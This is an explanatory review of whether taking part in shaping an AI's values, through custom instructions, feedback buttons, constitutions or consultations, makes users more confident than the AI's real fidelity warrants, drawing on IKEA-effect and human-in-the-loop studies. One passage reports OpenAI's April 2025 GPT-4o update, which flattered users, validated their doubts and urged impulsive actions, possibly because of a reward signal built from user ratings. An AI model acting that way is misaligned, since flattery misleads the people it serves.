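# Whether helping specify an AI's values inflates users' confidence in its fidelity

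## What it means to help specify an AI's values, and how confidence can outrun fidelity

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude often have to choose between answers that reflect different values. When someone asks whether to report a friend's tax fraud, a chatbot can lean towards loyalty or honesty, and no fact settles which it should choose. The companies that build these systems still make most of these choices, but they increasingly ask other people to help, and researchers are testing more ways to involve them. *Participation* is anything a person does to help decide what an AI should value, from changing a setting to drafting its principles.

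Helping specify an AI's values may bring the AI closer to a person's own. It may also make her more confident that the AI follows her values, and her confidence may grow faster than the match improves. People who feel sure of a system have less reason to check it, so a user who overestimates how far an assistant shares her values may let it make decisions that go against her wishes, and she may be slow to notice.

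### Ways of taking part

A user can help specify an AI's values with as little as a click. A ChatGPT user who finds an answer preachy, for example, can press the thumbs-down button beneath it, and such clicks are sometimes used to train the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down data into a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise.

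Custom instructions let users write down what they want from the assistant. A vegetarian, for example, might tell it never to suggest meat. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the text applies immediately to all chats and can run to 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most others. Users can also change settings without writing anything, such as turning down the assistant's warmth if they find it gushing. The help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists controls for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis, and says only that ChatGPT "will try to follow" the choice. These settings concern taste more than values, and a user who adjusts all of them still gives no guidance about loyalty or honesty.

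Written principles govern a whole system. For instance, a school's staff might agree that its homework assistant must never hand over a finished essay. AI companies write much longer sets of principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces the document that the company uses in training Claude. OpenAI's employees write its counterpart, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), they have changed it many times in response to public feedback.

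Interviews draw out more than a form can. A nurse might spend 15 minutes explaining which parts of her work she would never leave to a machine. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) reported 1,250 interviews of 10 to 15 minutes with working people, conducted by Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* extended the method to users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Both projects asked about people's experience of AI and their hopes and fears for it, so any influence the answers have on Claude's values is indirect. Researchers have also tried to learn people's values without asking questions, as in *AI and My Values* (2026), which drew them from ordinary chats. In a public consultation, a company puts its questions to a large sample at once. A participant might rank four possible answers to a political question, much as about 1,000 people did for OpenAI's *Collective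 alignment* (2025).

### From a person's input to the AI's behaviour

All of these routes begin with *value elicitation*, a procedure for finding out what people value so that developers can build or instruct an AI to follow it. If many people take part, someone has to combine their answers. Developers then train the result into the model or put it in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it responds. Finally, the model is used in situations that nobody mentioned. Fidelity, the match between the AI's choices and the person's own, can drop at any of these steps.

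Asking people for their values loses information because people find values hard to put into words. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, describe values as abstract and tacit, and observe that most interfaces therefore collect preferences, which are easier to express but aren't the same as values. The vegetarian who bans meat recipes, for example, may care about animals, the climate or her cholesterol, so the assistant can infer little from the ban when she asks about leather shoes. What people report about themselves can also differ from what they do. In Anthropic's interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as helping them with tasks and 35% as doing tasks for them, while the company's analysis of actual Claude conversations found an almost even split. The two samples differed, and Anthropic lists several other possible explanations,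 so this is only weak evidence that people in interviews misreport what they do.

Even the wording of principles depends on the procedure. *Beyond Preferences*, a 2026 paper on learning principles from human reasons and values, prints a list of principles from each of two automated methods. One list includes acting impartially and avoiding harm to anyone. The other deals mostly with presentation, such as clear structure, polite language and plenty of detail.

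Combining participants' answers loses more fidelity, a problem that custom instructions and personal settings avoid. Arzberger and colleagues object that standard training reduces disagreement to a single signal. If 60 of 100 participants want blunt medical advice and 40 want gentle advice, a single default can match at most 60 of them. An AI may therefore be faithful to the majority but not to a particular participant, even one who took part as fully as everyone else. Consultations also require interpretation, since somebody must turn rankings of particular answers into general rules. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not checked its final proposals with the participants.

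The system then has to act on the values it has been given. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tested this step with 152 people's answers to a 57-item questionnaire about values. They had a language model give advice on dilemmas that were not used in its training, then compared the values expressed in the advice with each person's own ranking. They measured the match by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order of priorities and 0 means no relation. The model scored 0.13 with no information about the person and 0.29 with the full profile in its prompt. Naming only the values most relevant to each question raised the score to 0.37, and adding specially trained components to the model raised it to 0.52.

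Those figures need some caution. The main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is small and, by late 2026, old. Stronger models may follow a profile better, although the prompting methods ranked in the same order on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A second AI scored the advice, and its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.48, so some of the apparent mismatch may be measurement error. These limitations less easily explain why participants who ranked power, status or achievement highest got a poorer match under every method, though they had answered the same 57 questions as the rest. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that such priorities conflict with the model's cautious, prosocial defaults.

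Training on written principles can also fail. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind changes to the Model Spec and can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model that gives the right answers in training for unintended reasons may behave wrongly when circumstances change. Anthropic also says that Claude's outputs might not always follow its constitution.

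Someone who helps specify an AI's values knows what she typed or clicked, and she reads some of the assistant's answers, usually on subjects she already asks about. An ordinary chat window doesn't show her how a developer interpreted her input, whose views outweighed hers, or what the assistant would do in a case she hasn't raised.

### Fidelity, confidence and the gap between them

A researcher needs two numbers on the same scale to find out whether a person's confidence in the AI is warranted. The first is fidelity, *p*: the share of held-out cases on which the AI's choice matches the person's considered verdict. A *held-out case* is a test case that wasn't used to elicit her values. Otherwise, the test would reward an AI for repeating what she had already told it. The verdict must be considered because a hasty click may misstate her view. For a consultation, the verdicts are those of the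 group whose values the AI should follow.

*Confidence*, *c*, is the person's own estimate of *p*. A researcher can ask for it directly ("Out of 100 cases like these, in how many would it choose as you would?") or infer it from how much the person relies on the system. *Overconfidence* is the amount by which *c* exceeds *p*. If participation changes confidence by Δ*c* and fidelity by Δ*p*, it changes the gap *c* − *p* by Δ*c* − Δ*p*.

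An invented example shows why both changes matter. Suppose one group of people receives an assistant with standard values, while a similar group first spends an hour telling the assistant about their own values.

| Invented example | Fidelity *p* | Confidence *c* | Gap *c* − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without participation | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| With participation | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Change | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

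After the hour of participation, the assistant matches its users in 76 cases out of 100, up from 70. But users' confidence rose by 0.20 while fidelity rose by only 0.06, so confidence grew by 0.14 more than the improvement warrants. Users who had slightly underrated the assistant now overrate it by 0.12. Researchers need to measure both quantities to detect this, because fidelity alone would make the exercise look like a success, and confidence alone would not show whether users had been fooled or had correctly noticed a better product.

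Real measurements are noisier. With 50 held-out cases per person, the standard error of one person's *p* is about 0.06, as large as the improvement in the example, so a study needs many people or many cases to detect it. The study also needs to ask about confidence on the same scale as fidelity, because a percentage cannot be subtracted from an answer of 6 on a seven-point scale of agreement.

### Why sham participation is useful

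Surveying people who have helped shape an AI and people who have not would do little to show whether participation raises confidence, because those who volunteer for a consultation or write custom instructions may already have thought well of AI. If volunteers would have rated an assistant's fidelity at 0.80 without taking part, and everyone else rates it at 0.68, the survey will show a difference of 0.12 that participation did not cause.

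Assigning people to the two groups at random removes that problem, but another remains because participation may actually improve the AI. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) raise this objection to earlier research in which users preferred systems they could control. Those users may have preferred the systems simply because the feedback had made them work better.

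*Sham participation* avoids this problem by having people give input that, unknown to them, changes nothing. Fidelity is then the same for everyone, so Δ*p* is zero and any rise in confidence is unwarranted. In their first experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues showed participants three rounds of 30 images in which a supposed AI had marked human faces. They told some participants that the system would update between rounds from their feedback, and staged a 45-second pause for the supposed update. They told others only that their responses would go to researchers for quality control. The system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. After each round, participants estimated this accuracy as a percentage, which puts *c* and *p* on the same scale. A separate questionnaire measured trust.

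The method depends on participants believing that the system used their feedback. Participants in the update conditions averaged 4.71 out of 7 when asked whether it had done so correctly, only a little above the midpoint, so a fair number probably had doubts. Also, whether a system has found a face is a matter of fact, and people may judge differently when the question is whether a system matches their values.

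Someone who hears that her feedback is improving a system has a sensible reason to raise her estimate of it, but in a sham experiment what she hears is false. Suppose a sham version of the invented assistant raised confidence by 0.05. None of that rise would be warranted, yet the same rise would be justified in a working version that improved by 0.06. Sham studies isolate the psychological effect of taking part, but researchers still have to measure how much a real system improved to learn whether it leaves its users overconfident.

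### What "trust" can mean

Many studies measure something close to confidence under the name "trust". A teacher might like her school's AI assistant because it is friendly, use it every day because the school has bought nothing else, and accept its rules because the staff voted on them. She might still expect it to decide as she would in only six cases out of ten. If asked whether she trusts it, she could reasonably say yes or no.

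Users who tried OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in small tests seemed to like it, even though it behaved in ways that the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged. OpenAI released the update partly because of their response, but began to withdraw it within days because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks that the reward signal built from users' ratings may have contributed. If so, users' participation made the model more agreeable and less faithful to its stated principles.

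Willingness to use a system is an equally uncertain guide to users' confidence in it, because reliance indicates confidence only where people are free to decline the AI's help. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much, and that they can misjudge how well a system performs. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that research on explainable AI risks confusing trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is a behaviour.

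Questionnaires can also mix different kinds of confidence. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a survey of public perceptions of AI, measured willingness to adopt AI separately but built its trust index from three beliefs: that AI's output will be accurate, that AI will benefit most people, and that it will be safe to use. Someone who thinks AI is accurate but bad for society can get the same score as someone who thinks the reverse. If helping specify an AI's values raised such an index, the total wouldn't show whether people had come to expect more accurate answers. Researchers can also ask users directly whether an answer reflects their values, which instruments like the Perceived Value Alignment Scale try to do more systematically. But Poole and Jahanbakhsh avoided this question because other qualities of the answer can influence the reply.

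*Acceptance*, unlike all of these, is a willingness to live with a system or decision because of the process that produced it, whether or not one thinks it accurate. A participant can accept an AI's rules while knowing that they differ from her own, just as a voter can accept the result of a fair election that her candidate lost.

Three views of participation follow from these distinctions. The first is that it inflates confidence, because people overrate what they have helped to make. Psychologists call this the IKEA effect, after the furniture that buyers assemble themselves. The second is that confidence falls or stays the same, because people who correct a system see its mistakes up close. The third is that participation mainly makes people more accepting, through the *voice effect*. People tend to judge a procedure fairer when they have had a hearing, even if they did not influence the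 result, and they can judge it fairer without believing that the AI matches them any better.

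## The case that effort and ownership inflate confidence

People who think that participation inflates confidence argue that we tend to overvalue what we helped to make. Gardeners often prefer their own vegetables to better ones from a shop, and users may judge an AI's values too kindly for the same reason. A nurse who spends 15 minutes explaining what she would never leave to a machine has put work into the assistant, so she has some reason to regard its principles as partly hers. She may not notice for months that the assistant has misread her views on patient confidentiality, because that mistake is harder to see than the lean of a badly built bookshelf.

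The evidence for this view comes mostly from experiments with much simpler things than an AI's values.

### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) asked 52 students to bid real money for a plain black storage box. Some students first assembled the box themselves, while others inspected a ready-made one. The researchers then drew a random price, and students who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Because their bids didn't set the price, students had no reason to bid more or less than the box was worth to them. Builders bid $0.78 on average, 63% more than the $0.48 the others bid for an identical box.

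In the second experiment, students folded an origami frog or crane and bid an average of $0.23 for their own work, while other students offered $0.05 for the same pieces. Another group offered $0.27 for frogs and cranes folded by two experienced research assistants, so the novices valued their own work almost as highly as outsiders valued the experts'.

A high bid may reflect only sentiment, since a parent can treasure a child's drawing without thinking that anyone else would buy it. Norton and colleagues therefore had 14 more students fold cranes, bid for them and estimate what the average student at their university would bid. The students bid $0.19 and expected others to bid $0.21. If outsiders would have bid as little as they did in the main experiment, the students overestimated others' bids about fourfold. This is the paper's closest evidence of overconfidence, because an estimate of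 other people's bids can be wrong. But the sample was tiny and there was no comparison group of students who had folded nothing, so folding may not have caused the error.

The other two experiments tested whether the work has to succeed. In one, 118 students worked in pairs, each with a different small Lego set, and bid on both their own set and their partner's. Students who built their sets bid $0.84 for their own and $0.42 for their partner's. Those who received ready-made sets bid $0.32 and $0.26. A third group, who built their sets and then took them apart, bid $0.43 and $0.29. Only the first group's preference for their own sets was statistically significant, even though the sets had no more than 12 pieces and anyone could have rebuilt one quickly.

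In the last experiment, 39 students worked on a storage box, but the researchers stopped some of them two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46, and those who were stopped bid $0.59. Norton and colleagues conclude that work adds value only when people complete it. The Lego result supports the conclusion better than this experiment, which cannot show that unfinished work adds nothing because every student did some building. If completion does matter, a questionnaire that ends with the message "Your assistant now reflects your values" would give users the same feeling of success as the students who finished the box, even if the message were false.

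### Designing a product on a screen

Specifying an AI's values is more like designing a T-shirt on a website than folding or assembling something by hand. Franke, Schreier and Kaiser (2010) studied this kind of design in *The "I Designed It Myself" Effect in Mass Customization*. They first interviewed 37 students who had just designed a T-shirt, a scarf or a phone cover online. When asked why they liked the result, 70% gave reasons to do with having created it, such as "It's from me!" for a phone cover.

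People who design something freely usually get a product that suits them, which is a good reason to pay more for it. In their next study, Franke and colleagues removed that reason by having everyone bid on the same college T-shirt. Students who only saw the shirt on a poster bid €4.75 on average. Others spent about 23 minutes recreating the design with an online tool and then bid €6.85 for the shirt they had made, 44% more. A third group also recreated the design but then bid on the shirt in the poster, and offered only €5.26. The third group had spent just as long with the design and received as much attention from the researchers, so familiarity, a good mood or a wish to please cannot easily account for the second group's higher bids.

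The students were copying somebody else's design. Franke and colleagues expect a larger effect where people have real creative freedom, and a user who writes her own principles has far more of it than the students did.

### Why people value what they make

Psychologists disagree about the cause, and each explanation leads to a different prediction about AI. If effort is responsible, a long interview should inflate confidence more than setting a slider. If people are proud of having succeeded, finishing the interview successfully may matter more than its length. If a feeling of ownership is responsible, even a small contribution might inflate confidence. And if people are paying for a better fit to their taste, they aren't making a mistake, since an assistant built from a user's answers may suit her better.

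Fit explains part of what people will pay for a product they design freely. In *Why Customers Value Mass-customized Products* (Franke and Schreier, 2010), 186 people designed scarves and bid for them. Their bids reflected both how well they expected the scarf to suit them and how much they had enjoyed designing it. But fit cannot explain a premium for identical boxes or a copied T-shirt.

Effort justification is the idea that people who have worked for something persuade themselves that it was worth the trouble. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made women go through an initiation before joining a discussion group, and those who had the most embarrassing initiation gave a dull discussion the highest ratings. But the Lego students who dismantled their sets had done more work than the builders and bid less. Research with children also counts against effort as the explanation.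 Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser report in *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect* that in earlier work, the value children placed on their creations did not depend on how much effort they had put in.

Pride better explains the results of the adult experiments. Across their five studies, Franke and colleagues found that feelings of accomplishment helped explain the premium, which also varied with how the product turned out and how much people felt they had contributed. The earlier research with children found that displaying a creation to others made no difference to how much the children valued it. That is evidence against showing off as the explanation, though a child can be proud of a toy that nobody else sees.

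Psychological ownership is the feeling that a thing is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, reproduced the original effect and concluded that psychological ownership explains it. Marsh and colleagues point out that the evidence for this explanation is correlational. People who felt more ownership also valued their creations more, but they may have felt more ownership because they liked what they had made.

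To study ownership of shared work, Marsh and colleagues gave 128 children aged five and six, half in Britain and half in India, the parts of a foam monster. Some pairs built one monster together, while in other pairs each child built their own. The children then divided ten coins between each toy and another item to show how much they valued it. In both countries they valued their own monster above an identical copy, and sharing the work did not weaken the effect, although the researchers had expected it to among the British children. Public consultations on AI also divide authorship among participants, so this result gives some support to the view that they could inflate confidence. The comparison is limited, however, because one of 1,000 people ranking answers for OpenAI cannot identify their own contribution to the result, as a child who built half a monster can.

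### How large the effect is

Pelled's dissertation, *When labor leads to persuasion* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2023), combined 45 studies of how people value things they have made or designed. The average effect was 0.57 standard deviations, so a typical maker valued the product more than about 72% of non-makers did. Results varied widely between studies. The effect was 0.34 for products that participants created by pressing a button on a 3D printer, which takes about as much effort as moving a slider, and the margin of error just included zero. Pelled could not show that this effect differed from the effect for other products.

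The true average is probably smaller than 0.57, because small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, as happens when researchers don't publish disappointing findings. Two statistical tests detected this pattern, and a standard correction lowered the estimate to 0.38. The remaining effect is modest. A typical maker would value the product more than about 65% of non-makers do.

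In the 13 studies that measured feelings of ownership, stronger feelings went with larger effects. Pelled suggests that effort may matter mainly because it makes people feel like owners. Customising a product made no overall difference. One study in Pelled's review also gives a reason for caution about AI in particular. Fink and Geldman (2017) found that people who built a mobile app would pay no more for it than people who had not, and that those who had to design it themselves would pay less.

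### Assembling an argument

Drafting principles for an AI involves working on a text, and Pelled ran three experiments to test whether such work makes a text more convincing. Some participants read a short paragraph in favour of using sunscreen or flossing. Others received the same paragraph in pieces and put it in order. Both groups then rated the text, estimated how much the editing work was worth and gave their own views on the health advice. The third experiment used only the sunscreen text and had an easy and a hard version of the task. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people who assembled the text and the second is for people who only read it.

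| Experiment | Rating of the text (out of 7) | Value of the editing work | Agreement with the advice (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 students | 4.89 / 5.14 | $9.49 / $7.06 | 5.88 / 6.14 |
| 95 students | 5.57 / 5.65 | $12.07 / $8.60 | 5.85 / 6.07 |
| 534 US adults, easy task | 5.95 / 5.79 | $13.21 / $11.16 | 5.48 / 5.50 |
| 534 US adults, hard task | 6.04 / 5.79 | $12.20 / $11.16 | 5.41 / 5.50 |

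People who assembled the text consistently put a higher price on the editing than readers did, but they did not consistently think better of the text itself. They agreed with it slightly less than readers did in every comparison, though these overall differences could have been due to chance. Pelled still concludes that assembly can persuade, because in the third experiment people who worked harder rated the text more highly, and people who rated it more highly agreed with it more. But among people who gave similar ratings, those who worked harder tended to agree less, and the two tendencies offset each other, leaving no overall effect.

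Half the adults in the third experiment also chose a colour scheme for the text's web page. They felt no more attached to the text than the other half did, and they rated it a little lower. This counts against the idea that adjusting an assistant's tone or emojis would make users think better of its principles.

A defender of the inflation view could fairly object that these participants were sorting another person's sentences, while someone who drafts principles supplies her own reasons. Older research on self-persuasion, which Pelled reviews, gives this objection some support. Janis and King (1954) found that people who improvised a speech changed their minds more than people who listened to one. In a 2019 study by Schwardmann and colleagues, experienced debaters argued for a randomly assigned side and were afterwards more confident that it was right.

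Becoming more convinced of a principle is different from becoming more convinced that an AI follows it. Suppose a teacher writes a rule that a homework assistant must never give away an answer, and writing it makes her believe in it more firmly. Her considered judgments will then move closer to the rule. If the assistant follows the rule, it will be more faithful to her judgments than before, even though the software hasn't changed, and some extra confidence will be justified. She will be overconfident only if she also assumes, without checking, that the assistant follows the rule.

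### Images, robots and portfolios

Researchers have begun to look for the IKEA effect in work with AI. Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann (2024), in *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI*, ran an online experiment in which 174 people in Germany created images with a generative AI. Participants valued the images more when the collaboration had required more human effort, which is direct evidence that the effect can occur when a machine does much of the making. But people can see an image in full and need only decide whether they like it, whereas they see an assistant's values one case at a time and can be wrong about them.

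*IKEA effect and empathy for robots* (Tsumura and Yamada, 2025) addresses whether assembling a robot can strengthen a person's relationship with it. Even if it can, that would not settle whether assembling the robot also increases confidence in it, because people can empathize with a robot and still expect it to make mistakes.

Financial portfolios are a better test, because investors form beliefs about how a portfolio will perform. In an online experiment reported in *MyPortfolio* (Brunner, Gamm and Mill, 2022), participants each built a portfolio by adjusting asset weights until its risk and return matched a target. They then valued and traded this portfolio and a second one they had not built. They owned both and had the same information about each. The task seemed well suited to producing an IKEA effect, since participants found it complex but enjoyable and were proud to have finished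 it.

Building a portfolio gave participants a sense of ownership, and they felt more attached to it than to the other one. But they valued it only 0.14% more, and the margin of error ruled out a difference above 0.54%. They did not expect it to earn more or carry less risk, either before or after seeing new price information, and they were no slower to sell it.

That is a serious problem for the inflation view, though two features of the experiment limit what it implies for AI. One is that participants had the same facts about both portfolios, which may have limited how much attachment could affect their judgement. Users of an assistant rarely have comparable information, such as a figure for how often it would decide as they would. The people who folded cranes and overestimated their price had no figures either. If attachment affects beliefs mainly when facts are scarce, it would probably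 affect beliefs about an AI's values. But nobody has shown that this explains why the crane and portfolio results differ, and the evidence from the cranes is very weak.

Brunner and colleagues also deliberately removed choice. Participants worked towards a target that someone else had set, while a user who specifies an AI's values decides what the target should be. Choice may well change how people behave. In *Nudging against panic selling*, Zokaei Ashtiani, Rieger and Stutz found that investors who had helped to select their risky investments were less inclined to sell after a crash. Holding on can benefit investors, because people who sell in a panic often miss the recovery, but a user would gain nothing by standing by an assistant that had repeatedly misjudged her wishes. However, investors may hold on because they are attached to their choices or dislike admitting a mistake, so their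 behaviour does not prove that they expected better returns.

### From a higher price to overconfidence

Most of these experiments measured what people would pay for a thing or how much they liked it, neither of which is an estimate of fidelity. A user might pay £8 a month for an assistant she had helped to set up and only £5 for an identical one, yet expect both to match her decision in 70 cases out of 100. She may pay more because she enjoys using something that feels like hers, or because she is grateful that someone asked for her opinion.

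The inflation view can be right about AI only if a user's sense of authorship extends from her answers to the system itself. The T-shirt designers could see their work on the finished product. A user who fills in a questionnaire sees only her answers, so she may feel she owns them but still see the assistant as the company's. Custom instructions probably create a stronger sense of authorship than a consultation does, because she can read her own words in the settings, unmixed with anyone else's.

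For attachment to inflate a user's confidence, it must also change what she predicts the assistant will do. The evidence on this step is the weakest, consisting mainly of conflicting results from 14 students with paper cranes and a careful experiment with portfolios. The portfolio study deserves more weight because it compared each person's beliefs about something she had built with her beliefs about something she hadn't. Its results make a large, automatic effect on beliefs unlikely, at least when people have good information.

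Finally, a user's confidence is inflated only if it rises by more than the assistant has improved. The experiments with boxes and T-shirts cannot settle whether it does, because the product stayed the same, whereas Poole and Jahanbakhsh's model gave better-matched advice once it had people's value profiles.

Any inflated confidence would also have to last once the user began using the assistant. The students who took their Lego sets apart lost most of their preference for them within minutes. A user who has to correct the same misjudgement every week may likewise feel that her work is being undone, and lose that confidence.

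## The case that giving input lowers confidence or leaves it unchanged

A teacher who corrects an AI homework assistant reads and approves its good answers quickly. When it writes a pupil's essay for him, she stops to work out what went wrong and types a correction. If someone later asks how often the assistant behaves as she wants, she will probably remember its failures more easily than its successes, and she may guess too low.

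The main argument against the inflation view is that correcting a system makes its errors stand out in a person's attention or memory. The evidence is closer to the question than the research on boxes and T-shirts, because the researchers asked people how accurate an AI was rather than what they would pay for it. But the AIs in these experiments found faces, recognised dogs and sorted texts, and nobody had to judge whether an AI shared their values.

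### Correcting a face detector

The argument began with an unexpected result in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020). The researchers had predicted that people would trust an AI more if it improved after they corrected it, and less if it did not. They showed 153 people 90 images in which an AI had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Everyone said whether each image was marked correctly. About half also corrected the images by deleting boxes that did not contain faces and drawing boxes around missed faces. The researchers told this group that the AI would learn from the corrections.

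In fact, the researchers had prepared every box in advance. Over three rounds, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. Everyone saw 18 mistakes in total.

People who made corrections rated the AI about 0.4 standard deviations less accurate than people who made none, and they trusted it less. The accuracy gap is about as large as the average IKEA effect after Pelled's correction for missing studies, but in the opposite direction. It appeared whether the AI improved or got worse. Participants who saw accuracy rise did notice, reporting more improvement than those who saw it stay the same and agreeing more strongly that the AI was using their input correctly.

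Honeycutt and colleagues suggested error salience as the explanation. Participants could approve a correct image quickly but had to work to fix each mistake, so they may have remembered the mistakes better. The researchers also considered the simpler possibility that people found making corrections annoying. Annoyance could easily lower trust, but it is less obvious why it would lower people's estimates of how many images the AI got right.

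The people in the experiment who redrew boxes also believed that the AI was learning from them, so either the redrawing or the belief could have lowered their opinion of it. Someone who thinks an AI is learning may, for example, expect more of it and judge its next mistake more harshly.

### Separating the corrections from the belief that the AI is learning

In July 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues published three further experiments. The first, the sham experiment described earlier, separated the two differences. Some of the 107 participants said only whether each image was right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. In each group, only some people believed that the AI was learning from them.

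Believing that the AI was learning had no detectable effect on perceived accuracy or trust. If giving input inflated confidence, people should have thought more highly of a system they believed they were improving. However, many participants probably doubted the supposed updates, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. A study with about 50 people on each side of a comparison has roughly an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.38 standard deviations, the size of the corrected IKEA effect.

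Making corrections seemed to matter more. At the end, participants who had corrected boxes rated the AI's change over the three rounds more negatively than those who had given simple feedback. The paper's abstract goes further, reporting that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. That was the 2020 result, but neither difference was statistically significant in the expanded experiment.

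Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. The reported figure was exactly 5% for perceived accuracy and just under 5% for perceived change. The two results are almost equally strong, so it would be a mistake to accept only one. Both are weak evidence that correcting an AI lowers people's opinion of it.

The results do not independently confirm the earlier study, because Honeycutt and colleagues reused the 2020 data for two of the four groups. One of these groups corrected boxes for an AI they thought was learning, and the other gave simple feedback to researchers. Honeycutt and colleagues recruited the remaining two groups later, so assignment to the four groups was not fully random.

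Across the whole experiment, participants also perceived the AI as less accurate in the last round than in the first, although it made the same number of mistakes in each. Checking an AI's work for ten minutes may therefore lower confidence even when people do not have to fix anything.

### Easy cases and hard cases

If the errors people see affect their confidence, that confidence should also depend on which cases they check. Many AI systems use *active learning*, in which a person labels the examples the system is least certain about, because those labels improve it most. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) tested how a run of difficult examples affects the person who labels them.

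In one study, researchers asked 605 people to help train an AI to recognise a breed of dog in photographs, many of them heavily pixelated. Each person checked the AI's labels on 25 images. After a ten-second pause for a supposed update, during which the AI learned nothing, they judged its labels on 25 new images, some easy and some hard, and could overrule any label they thought wrong. The groups differed in which images they checked during the training and in how much the screen showed about the AI's certainty. The choice of images had the clearer effect.

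| Images checked during training | Labels overruled afterwards | Trust afterwards (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| All hard | 22% | 3.98 |
| Hard ones first, then easy | 18% | 4.46 |
| Random order | 17% | 4.50 |
| Easy ones first, then hard | 17% | 4.55 |
| All easy | 11% | 4.87 |

People who had trained on hard images overruled twice as many labels as those who had trained on easy ones. This is good evidence that errors affect confidence, because everyone did the same work and believed the same thing about the update. But the effect may not depend on memory. The AI made more mistakes on hard images, so people who saw only those had a reason to doubt it. If they made a mistake, it was assuming that the training images were typical.

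People who checked only the easy images trusted the AI more than people who checked a random selection, so participation can also raise confidence when the cases are easy. Iuzzolino and colleagues did not include a group that skipped the training, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether taking part raised or lowered confidence overall.

The cases developers choose when they ask people about values could also affect confidence. A public consultation might concentrate on euthanasia and immigration because people disagree about them. Participants would then mostly see how the AI handles contentious questions, and might underestimate how often it would agree with them about ordinary requests. A questionnaire for new users with only simple examples could have the opposite effect.

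### Sorting textbook passages

In their second and third experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues (2026) used a task that left more room for opinion. An AI classified textbook passages as history or computer science and showed the five words that contributed most to each decision. It was right 80% of the time. One group reviewed the decisions and believed that their answers would go to researchers for quality control. A second group corrected the decisions. A third group also chose their own five words and ranked them by relevance. The researchers again falsely told the second and third groups that the AI was updating from their feedback.

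In the second experiment (144 participants) and the third (94), the amount of feedback people gave had no detectable effect on how accurate they thought the AI was, how much they trusted it or how relevant they found its words. Yet perceived accuracy rose over the three rounds in every group, including the one that gave no feedback.

In the second experiment, everyone read the passages in the same order, so the later ones might by chance have made the AI look better. The third experiment varied the order to rule this out, and perceived accuracy still rose, but by less. The order of the passages may not explain all of the difference, because the second experiment used paid online workers and the third used computing students.

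Confidence rose both among people who gave the AI feedback and in the comparison group, which gave none, so the cause was probably something everyone shared, such as growing used to the task or reading the AI's reasons. A researcher who had studied only the people who gave feedback would have seen their confidence rise while accuracy stayed the same, and might have wrongly concluded that participation inflates confidence. A company that surveys users before and after a month of adjusting their settings could make the same mistake.

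Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that participants gradually adjusted their ideas about what makes a passage historical to fit the AI's reasoning. Whatever the cause, people who thought the AI had improved were mistaken, but not necessarily overconfident. Someone who guessed 70% after the first round and 80% after the last would have ended with the right answer.

These experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect of feedback on confidence, in either direction. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 48 people in the second experiment and 31 in the third. Comparing two such groups would detect an effect of 0.38 standard deviations slightly less than half the time in the second experiment and about a third of the time in the third.

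### Matters of fact and matters of opinion

Honeycutt and colleagues explain the different results by what the feedback was about. A photograph either contains a face or doesn't, so people who correct a face detector are fixing its mistakes. But reasonable people can disagree about which five words best reveal a passage's subject, so someone who chooses her own words may feel that she is bringing the AI closer to her way of thinking, without necessarily seeing its original choices as errors.

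The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. The text task differed from the image task in several ways, such as having the AI give reasons for its decisions. Participants in both tasks also estimated the accuracy of a factual judgement, since every passage came from either a history or a computer science textbook. Only the choice of words was a matter of opinion. A direct test would give everyone the same material and vary only whether they corrected a fact or expressed a preference.

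By this reasoning, correcting an AI's values should do little to lower confidence when the question looks like a matter of opinion, such as whether to report a friend's tax fraud. But an error doesn't have to be factual to be salient, as long as the user is sure it is an error. If a vegetarian has told her assistant never to suggest meat and it recommends roast chicken, she will be sure it is wrong, and correcting it will feel much like deleting a box wrongly drawn around a lamp post.

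Other values leave more room for interpretation. A nurse may think an assistant's careful answer about what to tell a patient's family is reasonable, even though she would have answered differently. She may even come to agree with it, as the people who read textbook passages perhaps did. But whether a passage is about history or computer science doesn't depend on the reader's opinion, whereas a nurse who sincerely changes her view also changes the standard for judging whether the assistant is faithful to her.

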